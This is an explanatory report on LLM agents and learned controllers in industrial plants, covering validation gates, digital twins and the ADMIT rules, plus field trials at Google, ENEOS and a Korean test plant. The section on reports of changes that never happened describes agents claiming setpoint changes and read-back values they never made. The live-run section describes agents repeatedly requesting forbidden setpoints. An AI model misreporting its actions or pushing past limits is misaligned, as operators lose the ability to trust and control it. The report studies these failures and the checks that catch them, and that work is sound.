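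Comparing an agent's text with a reference answer isn't a good way to judge whether it completed the task. With a supervisor, GPT-4.1 completed the most tasks but had the least word overlap with the reference steps, because it wrote more.

A grader can also reward the wrong qualities. *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (Harbola and Purwar, 2025) describes a system that diagnoses bearing faults and recommends repairs. A model-based judge scored each answer on its depth, its relevance to the breakdown and whether it included specific actions. Small models scored lower, partly because they gave safer, more general advice. The criteria don't include whether the diagnosis is correct, so a detailed repair plan for the wrong fault could score well.

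The bearing frequencies in their paper provide a test case. When a bearing's outer ring stands still, damage to that ring causes one impact each time a rolling element passes it. The fault frequency is therefore the number of rolling elements times the rotation rate of the cage that holds them. The paper gives 16.71 Hz for the cage, 257.91 Hz for outer-ring faults and 183.77 Hz for inner-ring faults:

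$$\frac{257.91}{16.71} \approx 15.43, \qquad \frac{183.77}{16.71} \approx 11.00$$

A bearing can have 11 rolling elements but not 15.43, so the inner-ring and outer-ring labels appear to be swapped. A one-line calculation would reveal this error, which may be only in the table's caption. But an agent that used these labels would confuse the two faults, and its advice could still seem deep, relevant and specific.

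### Leaving the calculations to ordinary code

In the IBM system described by O'Donncha and colleagues, ordinary software summarises the evidence before the language model starts. It handles each type of meter differently. For a pump's running-hours counter, it calculates the change between readings, $\Delta_i = v_i - v_{i-1}$. A negative change means that someone reset the counter, and a run of zeros means that the pump was off. The software flags other changes if they fall outside the normal band:

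$$\bar{\Delta} \pm k\,s_{\Delta}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change, $s_{\Delta}$ its standard deviation and $k$ a constant that engineers choose. The language model receives these findings but not the raw readings, so it can't misclassify a reset counter as a fault unless the software does.

The language model labels each machine's condition, and separate software does the same using fixed rules. With a loose prompt, the two labels matched for about 70% of machines. With the rules in the prompt, agreement rose to about 90%, and the model listed about three findings per machine instead of five. Since the software already applies the rules exactly, it makes more sense to use its label and have the model explain it. The remaining disagreements could still help engineers find badly worded instructions or rules that need changing.

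These results measure how well the model follows the rules and the evidence, not how often its diagnoses match what technicians later find. Practitioners estimated that gathering and reviewing the data for one machine takes 20 to 30 minutes, while the system produces its summary in 15 to 30 seconds. This comparison leaves out the time someone still has to spend checking the summary, which the paper doesn't report.

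Ordinary code should handle equipment names, date ranges, counts, thresholds and checks that a record exists, because these have exact answers. A language model is more useful where the wording varies too much for fixed rules. If a technician wrote "same noise as last spring" in the repair notes for pump P-201, the model could work out that the note refers to an earlier fault and write a query for it. Code would then confirm the pump and the dates, and the planner could read the original record before accepting the connection.

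## Automated changes to setpoints on working plants

If an agent has write access to a setpoint, its mistake may reach the equipment before anyone notices, whereas a planner can reject a wrong diagnosis before anyone acts on it. Companies have for years let learned controllers change settings, but those controllers output only numbers. Language models have begun to change settings more recently, mostly in tests.

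### From advice to action

Many processes respond slowly. In a test chamber at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, raising the setpoint for the incoming air by 1 degree warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 degrees, according to Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*. The time constant is about three hours, which means that roughly 63% of the warming happens in that time. If $K$ is the warming per degree and $\tau$ the time constant, a setpoint change of $\Delta u$ has warmed the chamber after time $t$ by about:

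$$\Delta T(t) = K\,\Delta u\,\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

For a 3-degree change, this is about 0.03 degrees after ten minutes and eventually about 0.5 degrees. An agent that checks after ten minutes may conclude that its command had no effect and send another. The chamber could overshoot hours later.

Process units also affect one another, and a model of one pump's bearing can't predict those effects. Slowing P-201 to protect its bearing reduces the flow of cooling water to every machine the pump supplies. The controllers on those machines may open their valves further to compensate, which leaves them less room to respond to the next disturbance.

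Small setpoint changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a rule lets the agent lower a pump's speed by at most 2% at a time. Ten 2% cuts would lower the speed by about 18%, since $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$. A plant therefore needs a limit on the total change as well as on each step, and a wait between steps so that earlier changes can take effect.

The agent also has to confirm that each command worked. The control system may reject a command or adjust it to fit a limit, and an operator may overwrite it a minute later. Reading the setpoint back confirms only the value in the controller. To confirm that a pump has slowed down, for example, the agent needs a measurement of the pump's speed or flow.

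### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. DeepMind claimed a 40% reduction in the cooling bill. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, August 2018) reported that the software now managed the cooling at several data centres by itself.

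Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that data centre operators asked for automated control because applying the AI system's recommendations themselves took too much effort. Every five minutes, neural networks use thousands of sensor readings to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The software discards actions that would break a safety limit or have uncertain effects, then sends the best remaining ones to the data centre. The local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them. Operators can switch back to rule-based control at any time.

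Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. This is a company figure from a before-and-after comparison. It isn't directly comparable with the earlier 40%, partly because Google deliberately restricted the direct controller to a narrower range of conditions.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials at two commercial sites, run with Trane, which makes building-control systems. The software learned from the results of its actions which ones led to the lowest energy use. It controlled up to 12 settings on the cooling plant at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, it alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller. In hours with similar weather and cooling demand, the plant used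 9% less energy under the new software at the university and 13% less at the other building.

The software considered up to 100,000 possible actions at each step. Several neural networks predicted how each action would affect quantities with a limit, such as a water temperature. If $\mu$ is their average prediction and $\sigma$ measures how much they disagree, the software kept an action only if:

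$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

Here $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how cautious the software is. An action with uncertain effects therefore has to stay further from the limit.

Writing down all the limits proved hard. Facility managers could recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. The list grew to 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, and some conflicted, so at times the software had no permitted action. Engineers had to work out with Trane which limits were necessary.

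Past data was also less useful than expected. The rule-based controller had chosen many of the same settings throughout, so early models learned to predict energy use from the plant's state alone. Their predictions were accurate on past data but did not help in choosing a different setting.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two building experiments as field tests rather than a lasting rollout. It doesn't count the system in Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because that would require a public primary source ruling out predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. In practice the difference may be small, since both systems predict the results of many actions and pick the best.

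### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, let software directly set valve positions, rather than setpoints, on a distillation column in Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant at the time, and its rubber business later became ENEOS Materials. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored, operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes because conventional control had failed to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

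Engineers trained the software on a simulator of the plant and checked its choices against past and live data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The software then controlled the valves for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with the plant's existing interlocks active. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the column made only good-quality product during this time.

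Some operators were nervous. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The operators could have returned to normal control at any time, but an operator who asks first may act too late. A plant should tell operators in advance that they don't need permission to stop the AI.

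ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after almost a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) claims that the system used 40% less steam than manual control, but the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than the column's total. Yokogawa also claims that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But its later account describes a new version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown, which weakens the claim if it was the same shutdown.

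The ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global said that by 2026 the system had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. This is the longest record of direct control among these cases, but it comes entirely from the companies involved. Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated controllers to control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Initial results include 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025.

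None of these controllers is described as using a language model. Each chooses values for a fixed set of variables and can't read a manual or an operator's note. There is much less evidence for language models. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning published up to March 2026. Only four had reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use. One of the systems reviewed chose setpoints in a real office, using heat maps, sensor data and feedback from the people working there.

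### Plant knowledge at a Korean test plant

The Korean study, published in October 2026, is one of the few to let language models change setpoints on industrial equipment. The plant supplies the test chamber with very dry air, like that in the dry rooms some factories need. A rotor containing drying material removes moisture from the air, and an air-handling unit then cools, heats or humidifies it. The equipment is commercial, and several research groups use the plant every day.

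Joo and Kim first tested whether knowledge of this particular plant helps an agent interpret its data. They built a structured record of 162 entries covering sensors, connections, assumptions and lessons from past incidents. Software used the same source material to produce a description of about 45,000 characters, which the agent received in its prompt. The researchers preregistered the test by recording their hypotheses and main comparisons in advance.

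The nine tasks used the plant's past records, and four were based on real incidents. Each included a tempting wrong answer. In one, the drying rotor had stopped twice outside its schedule. The tempting answer was a fault, but the unit's automatic control had caused both stops. Joo and Kim tested four open-weight models, which a plant can run on its own computers, and used another language model as the judge.

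With only the names, units and quality flags from the plant's display, the agents avoided the tempting answer 60.5% of the time. With the description, they avoided it 80.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for this gain of about 20 points runs from 3 to 38 points, and the results differed greatly between tasks:

| Tasks | Change in the share of errors avoided |
|---|---|
| Four where agents already avoided the error | No gain possible |
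| Three whose answer the description contained | 45 to 70 points higher |
| Two incidents whose lessons it did not contain | 13 points higher and 3 points lower |

Nearly all of the gain came from the three tasks where the description stated what the agents needed. A description is therefore useful for known problems, but this is weak evidence that it helps with new ones. The description also helped small models. On a broader score of how many correct findings an agent made, a model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.74 with the description, while one with about 750 billion scored 0.67 without it. A plant that keeps its data on site may therefore gain more from describing its equipment well than from running a larger model.

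Agents seldom looked for knowledge that they had to search for. The plant's staff record incidents and corrections in an operating journal, and one version of the test gave agents a tool to search it. They used the tool in only 4 of 80 attempts at diagnosis, and two of the four models never used it. In a further 144 attempts, Joo and Kim supplied the lesson from the relevant incident in three different ways:

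| Incident | Lesson in the description | Journal entry in the prompt | Entry only in the searchable journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation of the drying unit | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Shutdowns after low airflow | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Repeated self-stops of the drying unit | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Setpoint changes from an outside source | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The scores are shares of the available points, and a bonus can raise a score slightly above 1. In the oscillation task, the correct recovery was to switch the drying unit from automatic to manual. Agents earned full points for this when the lesson was in the description, but 41% of the points when it was only in the journal.

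Putting the journal entry in the prompt worked well, but the researchers had picked the right entry beforehand. The plant's journal and other documents total about 1.5 million characters, more than 30 times the length of the description. For everyday use, someone has to condense each lesson and add it to the description, or ordinary software has to search the journal on every request. Otherwise, the agent may never look for a note that P-201's vibration cable came loose last year.

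### Fourteen live runs

Joo and Kim then gave agents write access to the plant. Every command passed through a fixed safety layer, a validation gate made of ordinary software that was the same in every run. It checked four things in order:

1. The setpoint is on the list for this run.
2. The new value is within the permitted range.
3. No person has changed a setting at the plant recently.
4. The change respects the limits on step size, hourly change, total change and waiting time.

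If a command passed, the layer wrote the new value and read it back. It recorded every command, including the ones it refused.

Each run had one goal and one permitted setpoint. The first task concerned the dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense. Drier air has a lower dew point.

| | Dew-point task | Temperature task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Bring the dew point of the air leaving the chamber up to between −24 and −21 °C | Warm the chamber by 0.3 to 0.9 °C |
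| Permitted setpoint | Humidity, 3 to 7% | Incoming air temperature, 15 to 21 °C |
| Runs that reached the target band | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Time from the first command | 15 to 21 minutes | 57 to 65 minutes |

In one dew-point run, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the dew point approached the top of the band. Both unsuccessful temperature runs started with the chamber above its equilibrium temperature after other groups' daytime experiments. The agent issued no command for three hours in one of these runs, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so it is unclear whether either could have succeeded.

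The four successful temperature runs were surprisingly short. Based on the researchers' estimates of how the chamber responds, warming it by 0.3 degrees would take at least two hours, even with an immediate 3-degree setpoint change, the most that the total limit allowed. The chamber may respond faster than they estimated, or it may already have been warming. Runs with an unchanged setpoint would help separate the agent's effect from other causes.

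The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint not permitted in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one made too large a change in a single step. The agents knew only the goal, so they had to learn from refusals which setpoint they could change and how far. Eleven of the 15 forbidden requests were for the chilled-water setpoint. According to the plant's own guidance, it should be adjusted together with the incoming air, so an engineer with the same instructions might also have tried to change it.

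Repeated requests after a refusal are more worrying. One temperature run ended after five consecutive refusals because the agent kept requesting changes after it had reached the total limit. The first refusal gave the agent information it lacked, but the later ones suggest it failed to use that information. A clearer test would give agents the permitted setpoint and its limits at the start, then count any refusals that still occurred.

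The 25 refusals suggest that an agent will try any setting it associates with its goal, so a plant can't rely on the agent to stay within limits it hasn't been given. They don't mean that 25 accidents were prevented. The 36 accepted commands don't prove good judgement, since a value can satisfy every fixed limit and still be wrong for the current conditions.

These tasks were also mild. An ordinary feedback loop is good at moving one measurement by adjusting one setpoint, and the study didn't compare the agents with one. Nobody else changed a setting during the runs, so the check for recent human changes never had to block anything. And 14 runs is a small number. If they were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 98%. Even 14 runs without an accident would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an accident rate of up to about 19% per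 run:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/14} \approx 0.19$$

### Reports of changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it hadn't made. In one of these, a temperature run, it issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes. For four of the changes, it also gave values it claimed to have read back. Twice it saw that the setpoint hadn't changed, and both times attributed the difference to the plant.

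The chamber's slow response makes such a report hard to detect. Ten minutes after a real change, the temperature would look almost the same as if nothing had changed. An operator who believed the agent might eventually send a technician to find out why the equipment wasn't responding.

With GLM-5.2, the largest of the open-weight models, 24 to 68% of the factual claims in each run had no support in what the agent had just received or looked up. The share was 4 to 19% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a more advanced closed model that read the plant's data in every turn. Some unsupported claims may still have been true. In two GLM-5.2 runs, software added current readings to each prompt and prompted the agent again whenever it answered without using a tool. In these runs, 31 to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59% in similar runs, but these two runs were also shorter.

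Agents make false claims about their own work in other settings too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models on reviewing sets of files, with no broken tools and no pressure to hide anything. In 67.9% of runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the omission.

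Agents can also give false answers when their tools fail. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately introduced tool faults and tested four agents in 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6 to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Adding a monitor that compared the agent's work with the tools' actual outputs reduced the rate from 17.3% to 10.8%.

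*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when they are told about it, but mostly invent values when they have to infer it. A historian connection that fails should therefore return "connection failed" instead of an empty file. But a clear error message wouldn't have prevented the false reports during those three hours in Korea, because the agent never sent a command that could fail.

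An independent check on the action itself could catch this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found false claims of success in 3% of cases where a separate process could verify the agent's actions, compared with 44 to 52% in settings without one. The tasks also differed, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log, rather than the agent's account, should be the record of what happened. Ordinary software could also use this log to write the operators' status message. In the three-hour case, the message might have read: "No command since 14:10. Incoming air setpoint 18.0 °C, read back at 17:20."

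## Checking a proposed action before it is executed

The safety layer in the Korean live runs checked only the command and recent changes to the settings. A more thorough validation gate also checks the agent's evidence and predicts the action's effects. Researchers have tested gates like this on simulated plants, where they can repeat the same fault with and without each check.

### The gate as an algorithm

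A validation gate takes a proposed action and returns a decision. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write this as:

$$z = V(x, a, K, M)$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action, $x$ is the plant's current state, $K$ is the stored knowledge about the plant, and $M$ is a model of how the plant responds. The action goes ahead only if $z$ is "accept".

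Suppose P-201's agent proposes running the pump 10% slower until the repair on day 11. A gate could handle the proposal like this:

1. Receive the pump's name, the new speed and the duration in a fixed format, and read the plant's state directly from the control system.
2. Check that the agent has permission to change this setpoint and that the new speed is within its limits.
3. Check that the vibration readings cited by the agent exist, are recent and come from P-201, and that someone has completed any steps the procedure requires.
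4. Predict the cooling-water flow and the temperatures of the machines that depend on it, both with the change and without it.
5. Accept the change, block it, or substitute a safer one, such as a 5% reduction.
6. After a block, send the agent the reason so that it can revise the proposal. After a fixed number of attempts, switch to the planned fallback.

The quick checks come first so that the gate can reject a forbidden command without running a simulation. If the prediction takes two minutes, the gate should read the plant's state again before it releases the command, because a valve may have moved in the meantime.

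For actions with slow effects, the tutorial adds monitoring after the command to compare the plant's actual response with the prediction. If P-201's flow fell twice as far as predicted, the software could restore the old speed before anything overheated.

### ADMIT's rules for evidence and authority

ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) is a detailed set of rules for such a gate. The agent has to submit a record with its proposed action, diagnosis, evidence, completed checks and confidence, and how to undo the action. Five checks then decide whether the action is admissible, as Misra, Vyas and colleagues explain in *ADMITBench* (2026). The examples here are invented:

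| Check | What it covers | How a proposal for P-201 could fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Complete and valid record | It names a pump that doesn't exist |
| T1 | Evidence | It cites vibration readings from P-210 |
| T2 | Hazard | It doesn't mention the loss of cooling |
| T3 | Authority, procedure and reversibility | Nobody has confirmed that the standby pump works |
| T4 | Predicted consequences | A compressor overheats after 20 minutes |

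An action has to pass every check. If each $T_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the rule is:

$$\text{admissible} = T_0 \times T_1 \times T_2 \times T_3 \times T_4$$

An action that passed every check except the one on authority would still score 0.8 if the checks were averaged, but it gets no overall score under ADMIT.

Misra and colleagues assess the diagnosis separately from the action. An agent may correctly identify a loss of cooling and then propose an action it isn't permitted to take. It may also be unsure of the fault and rightly ask for another measurement, so ADMIT treats "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid actions. Poor evidence or abnormal conditions can reduce an agent's authority during an incident, but the agent can't gain authority by claiming that it needs more.

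Passing these checks shows only that an action follows the rules engineers wrote for that plant. The first release covers two examples, a reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues say it doesn't certify safety.

### Fixed rules, simulation or a second language model

A gate can use any of three methods to judge a proposal, alone or in combination:

| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
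|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Lists of permissions, limits and procedures | Forbidden commands, missing evidence, skipped steps | Permitted actions with bad physical effects |
| Digital twin | An accurate model and the plant's current state | Delayed effects and effects on other equipment | Anything outside the model or the forecast period |
| Second language model | Written criteria and a description of the situation | Actions that don't fit the suspected fault | Errors that both models make |

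Fixed rules take almost no computing time and always give the same answer. But they can't detect, for example, that a reactor will never reach a lower temperature setpoint because its cooling valve is already fully open. A digital twin can detect this by copying the plant's current state and simulating the next half hour. A language-model judge can only estimate the action's effect from a written description, so it is the easiest of the three to set up on a new plant but the hardest to verify.

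### Twenty faults on a simulated chemical plant

*OperAItor*, a study from Imperial College London, compares these methods on the simulated reactor and distillation column used earlier to illustrate feedback control. Half of its 20 scenarios had one fault, and the rest had two or three. The faults included a stopped pump, a leaking drum, a stuck heater and a misleading pressure sensor. The agent could change setpoints, reduce production, start a standby pump or operate some auxiliary equipment, but it couldn't override the 11 automatic protective functions.

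They tested four language models with five kinds of validation. The first only confirmed that the control system could carry out the command. The others added a language-model judge, a digital twin, ADMIT's fixed checks (T0 to T3), or those checks plus a 30-minute forecast (T0 to T4). An agent had up to four attempts to produce an acceptable plan.

Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With one, the number of stops was:

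| Model | No validation | Judge | Twin | Fixed checks | Fixed checks and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

In the first three rows, agents with validation had 5 to 8 stops. But the same models had 7 stops without validation, so nearly all of the improvement from 18 came from having an agent that could act. Many of the faults had a simple remedy. When a pump failed, for instance, the agent usually only had to start the standby pump. An ordinary automatic rule could do that, and the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues advises against using an agent where existing rules cover the problem. *OperAItor* does not compare its agents with such rules.

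Validation mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as the fault lasted. The plant then stopped 9 times without validation and 5 times with each of the twin and the fixed checks. In one scenario, where a hydrogen vent slowly lost capacity, the agent without validation kept reducing production and changing the pressure setpoint. This unbalanced the column and eventually stopped the plant, after the original fault had ended. The version with a judge failed in a similar way, while the twin selected an action that kept the plant running.

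An agent can also quickly make a fault worse. In another scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. The agent without validation lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller drained the drum faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes without an agent. The action that replaced the setpoint change reduced production and the amount of liquid leaving the drum.

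Llama, the smallest model, had 13 stops without validation, 7 with the fixed checks and 15 with a judge. Blocking bad actions can't explain all of the drop from 13 to 7. Without validation, Llama did nothing in the four scenarios where a single pump failed. With the fixed checks, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes, and a gate that only blocks actions couldn't have caused that. More likely causes are the structured record that the agent had to fill in, the feedback it received, or a planning step that the ADMIT versions used.

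The judge was another call to the same model that had proposed the action, so the two may have made the same mistakes. It rejected some useful actions and accepted some that led to stops. A stronger or different model might judge better, but the study didn't test one.

The three better models saved an estimated $209,000 to $265,000 of the $399,000 lost without an agent. These figures add little information beyond the number of stops, because an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop makes up about 90% of the loss.

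Each model ran each scenario only once with each kind of validation, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance. Two of ADMIT's four authors also wrote *OperAItor*, which makes an independent test more important.

### Time to decide

The simulated plant stood still while the agents and gates made their decisions. On a real plant, the fault would continue to develop. The average decision took this many seconds:

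| Model | No validation | Judge | Twin | Fixed checks | Fixed checks and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 20 | 118 | 28 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66 | 96 | 336 | 219 | 398 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 66 | 405 | 196 | 361 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 138 | 164 | 109 | 90 | 191 |

The single fault that stopped the plant fastest, after 6.9 minutes, was the loss of the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column. In a separate test, the monitoring software took 2 minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave about 290 seconds to respond. At their average speeds, Qwen and Mistral would have missed this deadline with either method that used a forecast, so their 7 stops are probably too optimistic for a real plant.

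Faster computers and simulating several possible actions in advance would both help. A plant could also let a fixed rule start the standby pump and leave the slower decisions to the agent.

### Four faults that no single action could fix

Four scenarios included the loss of cooling to the condenser, which turns vapour from the top of the column back into liquid. In an offline analysis, the researchers tried single actions such as starting a standby pump, reducing production, opening an emergency vent or changing a temperature setpoint. None kept the plant within its limits in the forecast. A combination might have worked, but the researchers didn't test any.

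The best single response was therefore to escalate. An agent gets no credit for escalating under a benchmark that counts every stop as a failure, even though a protective stop is often the safest outcome. A better measure for such faults would be whether the agent called for help early and avoided making the situation worse.

### Trying again after a rejection

Sending an agent the reason for a rejection can help it correct a mistake. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested this with two small, older models on two simulated plants. One fills and empties a set of tanks, and the other is a reactor with three feedback loops. A digital twin simulated each proposal, and fixed rules checked the result against the plant's limits. In the reactor tests, if the agent used up its five retries, a preset safe response took over and the run counted as a failure.

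| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, five kinds of fault | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Reactor, fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor, weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The paper's totals for the tanks, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, include ten more runs for each model, which appear to be the trials without a fault.

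When the cooling valve was stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries on average and always found acceptable settings. GPT-4o-mini succeeded only when its first proposal was acceptable. Otherwise, it kept proposing settings that didn't restore the reactor, even after receiving the gate's explanation of the problem. Retries seem to correct slips better than a wrong idea of how the plant works.

The tutorial proposes limiting retries for each kind of error instead of limiting the total number. If an agent makes the same error three times, for instance, a fourth attempt mostly wastes time. The tutorial also recommends that rejection messages include the violated limit, the size of the violation and the equipment involved. The advice is sensible, but the tutorial does not measure how much it helps.

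These tests favoured the agents, because the monitoring software told them which fault had occurred. Vyas and colleagues point out that the twin can check responses only to faults that engineers have already modelled. This kind of check is therefore weakest for unfamiliar faults, where an agent's flexibility might be most useful.

### An agent compared with predictive control

The studies so far compared using an agent with using none. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, also compared an agent combined with linear model predictive control (MPC) to MPC alone. Every five minutes, the agent chose purity targets for the two products of a simulated distillation column, and MPC adjusted the column to meet them. In the runs without an agent, MPC worked towards fixed targets.

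The main measure adds up the distance from the required purity over time, so lower is better. The figures are 95th percentiles, which show how each system did in its worse runs:

| Task | MPC alone | Agent above MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a new operating point | 162 | 59 |
| Recover from a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The agent had about a third of the error of MPC alone when the column had to reach operating points far from its usual one. The linear model inside MPC describes the column poorly at those points, and changing the targets can compensate. The agent was about ten times worse than MPC alone at rejecting disturbances, such as a sudden 20% rise in the feed. MPC already does this well, so an extra layer that moves the targets can easily interfere.

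The agent's advantage at new operating points is less certain. About 416 of its 800 runs at this task failed, so its average may mostly describe the easier cases. A second language model completed only 33 of 800 runs. The comparison also left out more advanced forms of MPC that adjust to new conditions, which would be the natural baselines there.

The evidence for the weakness during disturbances is stronger. The second model was also worse than MPC, though only by a factor of 1.7 to 2. In a smaller test without MPC, the agent sent its targets directly to ordinary PID controllers, and after every disturbance the column performed worse than it did with the same controllers and fixed targets.

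### The nine-limit gate

Rosenthal then added a software gate to check each proposal. It copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the new targets, and compared the result with nine limits. These covered the purity of both products, the liquid levels at the top and bottom, the range of the valves, and whether the compositions and flows were physically possible. If the forecast broke a limit, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last accepted target.

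The gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590, 534 of them because the forecast exceeded the upper purity limit for the top product. This limit and the required purity were both exactly 99%. After many disturbances, the controllers let the purity settle between 99.004% and 99.063%, so the forecast would exceed the limit even if the agent proposed exactly the required value.

Rosenthal also sorted the same 590 blocks by their effect:

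| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-target proposal with the required purity | 318 |
| Replaced the required purity with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier target to use | 51 |

Rosenthal describes the 318 proposals as actively harmful. At least 262 of them must be among the 534 blocks at the upper purity limit, because only 56 blocks had another trigger ($318 - 56 = 262$).

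This overlap makes the 318 corrections less impressive. In three kinds of disturbance at the column's usual operating point, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run. The agent therefore had no effect after its first proposal, and the column kept its required purity as the target. After a 20% drop in feed, blocking the proposals reduced the median error from 0.198 to 0.061. The gate improved the result mainly by preventing the agent from acting, which did not require distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

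At one operating point with a low feed, the gate rejected the first target, which was the required purity. There was no earlier target to fall back on, so all 50 runs ended immediately. Without a gate, the agent had behaved well at this operating point.

A simple remedy would be to aim slightly inside the limit. A target of 98.9% would leave a margin of 0.1 percentage points, more than the largest overshoot of 0.063. If slightly purer product is harmless, engineers could raise the limit instead. Rosenthal recommends leaving a margin but hasn't tested it.

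### Harm that builds up slowly

A gate that checks one proposal at a time can miss a gradual change. In 6 of 10 runs at another operating point, the agent without a gate treated the column's latest purity as its new target, so when a disturbance lowered the purity, the agent lowered the target to match and the purity fell further.

The early steps passed the gate because each led to a stable forecast within all nine limits. Once the target had drifted far enough, the gate began blocking further steps, which reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77. But the gate then held the last accepted target, which had already drifted, and none of the runs examined returned to the required purity within an hour. In an earlier test, the gate had sometimes blocked the agent's attempt to move the target back.

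A limit on total change, like the one in the Korean live runs, would catch this drift sooner if the gate measures each change from the original target. If it measures from the last accepted target, every small step can pass while the drift continues. When someone deliberately changes the plant's target, they should also reset the limit's starting point.

Part of the cause was an unclear prompt, which told the agent to minimise the error but didn't make clear that the required purity stayed fixed. Adding one instruction reduced the drifting runs from 6 of 10 to none. Some of the tenfold disadvantage against MPC may therefore come from the prompt, but Rosenthal didn't repeat the full comparison with the new wording.

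### Errors in the twin

No real plant has a twin as accurate as those in *OperAItor* and the distillation study. Each was an exact copy of the simulated plant, with the same equations, the same starting state and any fault already under way.

The faults are probably the hardest part to reproduce. *OperAItor*'s standard diagnosis software ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, but the twin didn't depend on this diagnosis because it copied the plant directly. On a real plant, engineers would have to give the twin a suspected fault. If the diagnosis is wrong, the twin may correctly simulate how an action would affect a plant with a different fault.

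One precaution is to run the forecast for each of the most likely faults and accept an action only if it is safe for all of them. In *OperAItor*, the top three suggestions always included at least one true fault. Running the forecast for all three would triple the computing time and still miss combinations of faults.

Engineers can also add a margin for the twin's ordinary errors, much as Luo and colleagues' cooling software did for its uncertain predictions. Suppose the twin predicts that slowing P-201 will warm a compressor to 78 °C, and the limit is 80 °C. If past forecasts were up to 3 degrees too low, the gate should block the change, because the compressor could reach 81 °C. A more accurate twin needs a smaller margin, so the gate blocks fewer changes unnecessarily.

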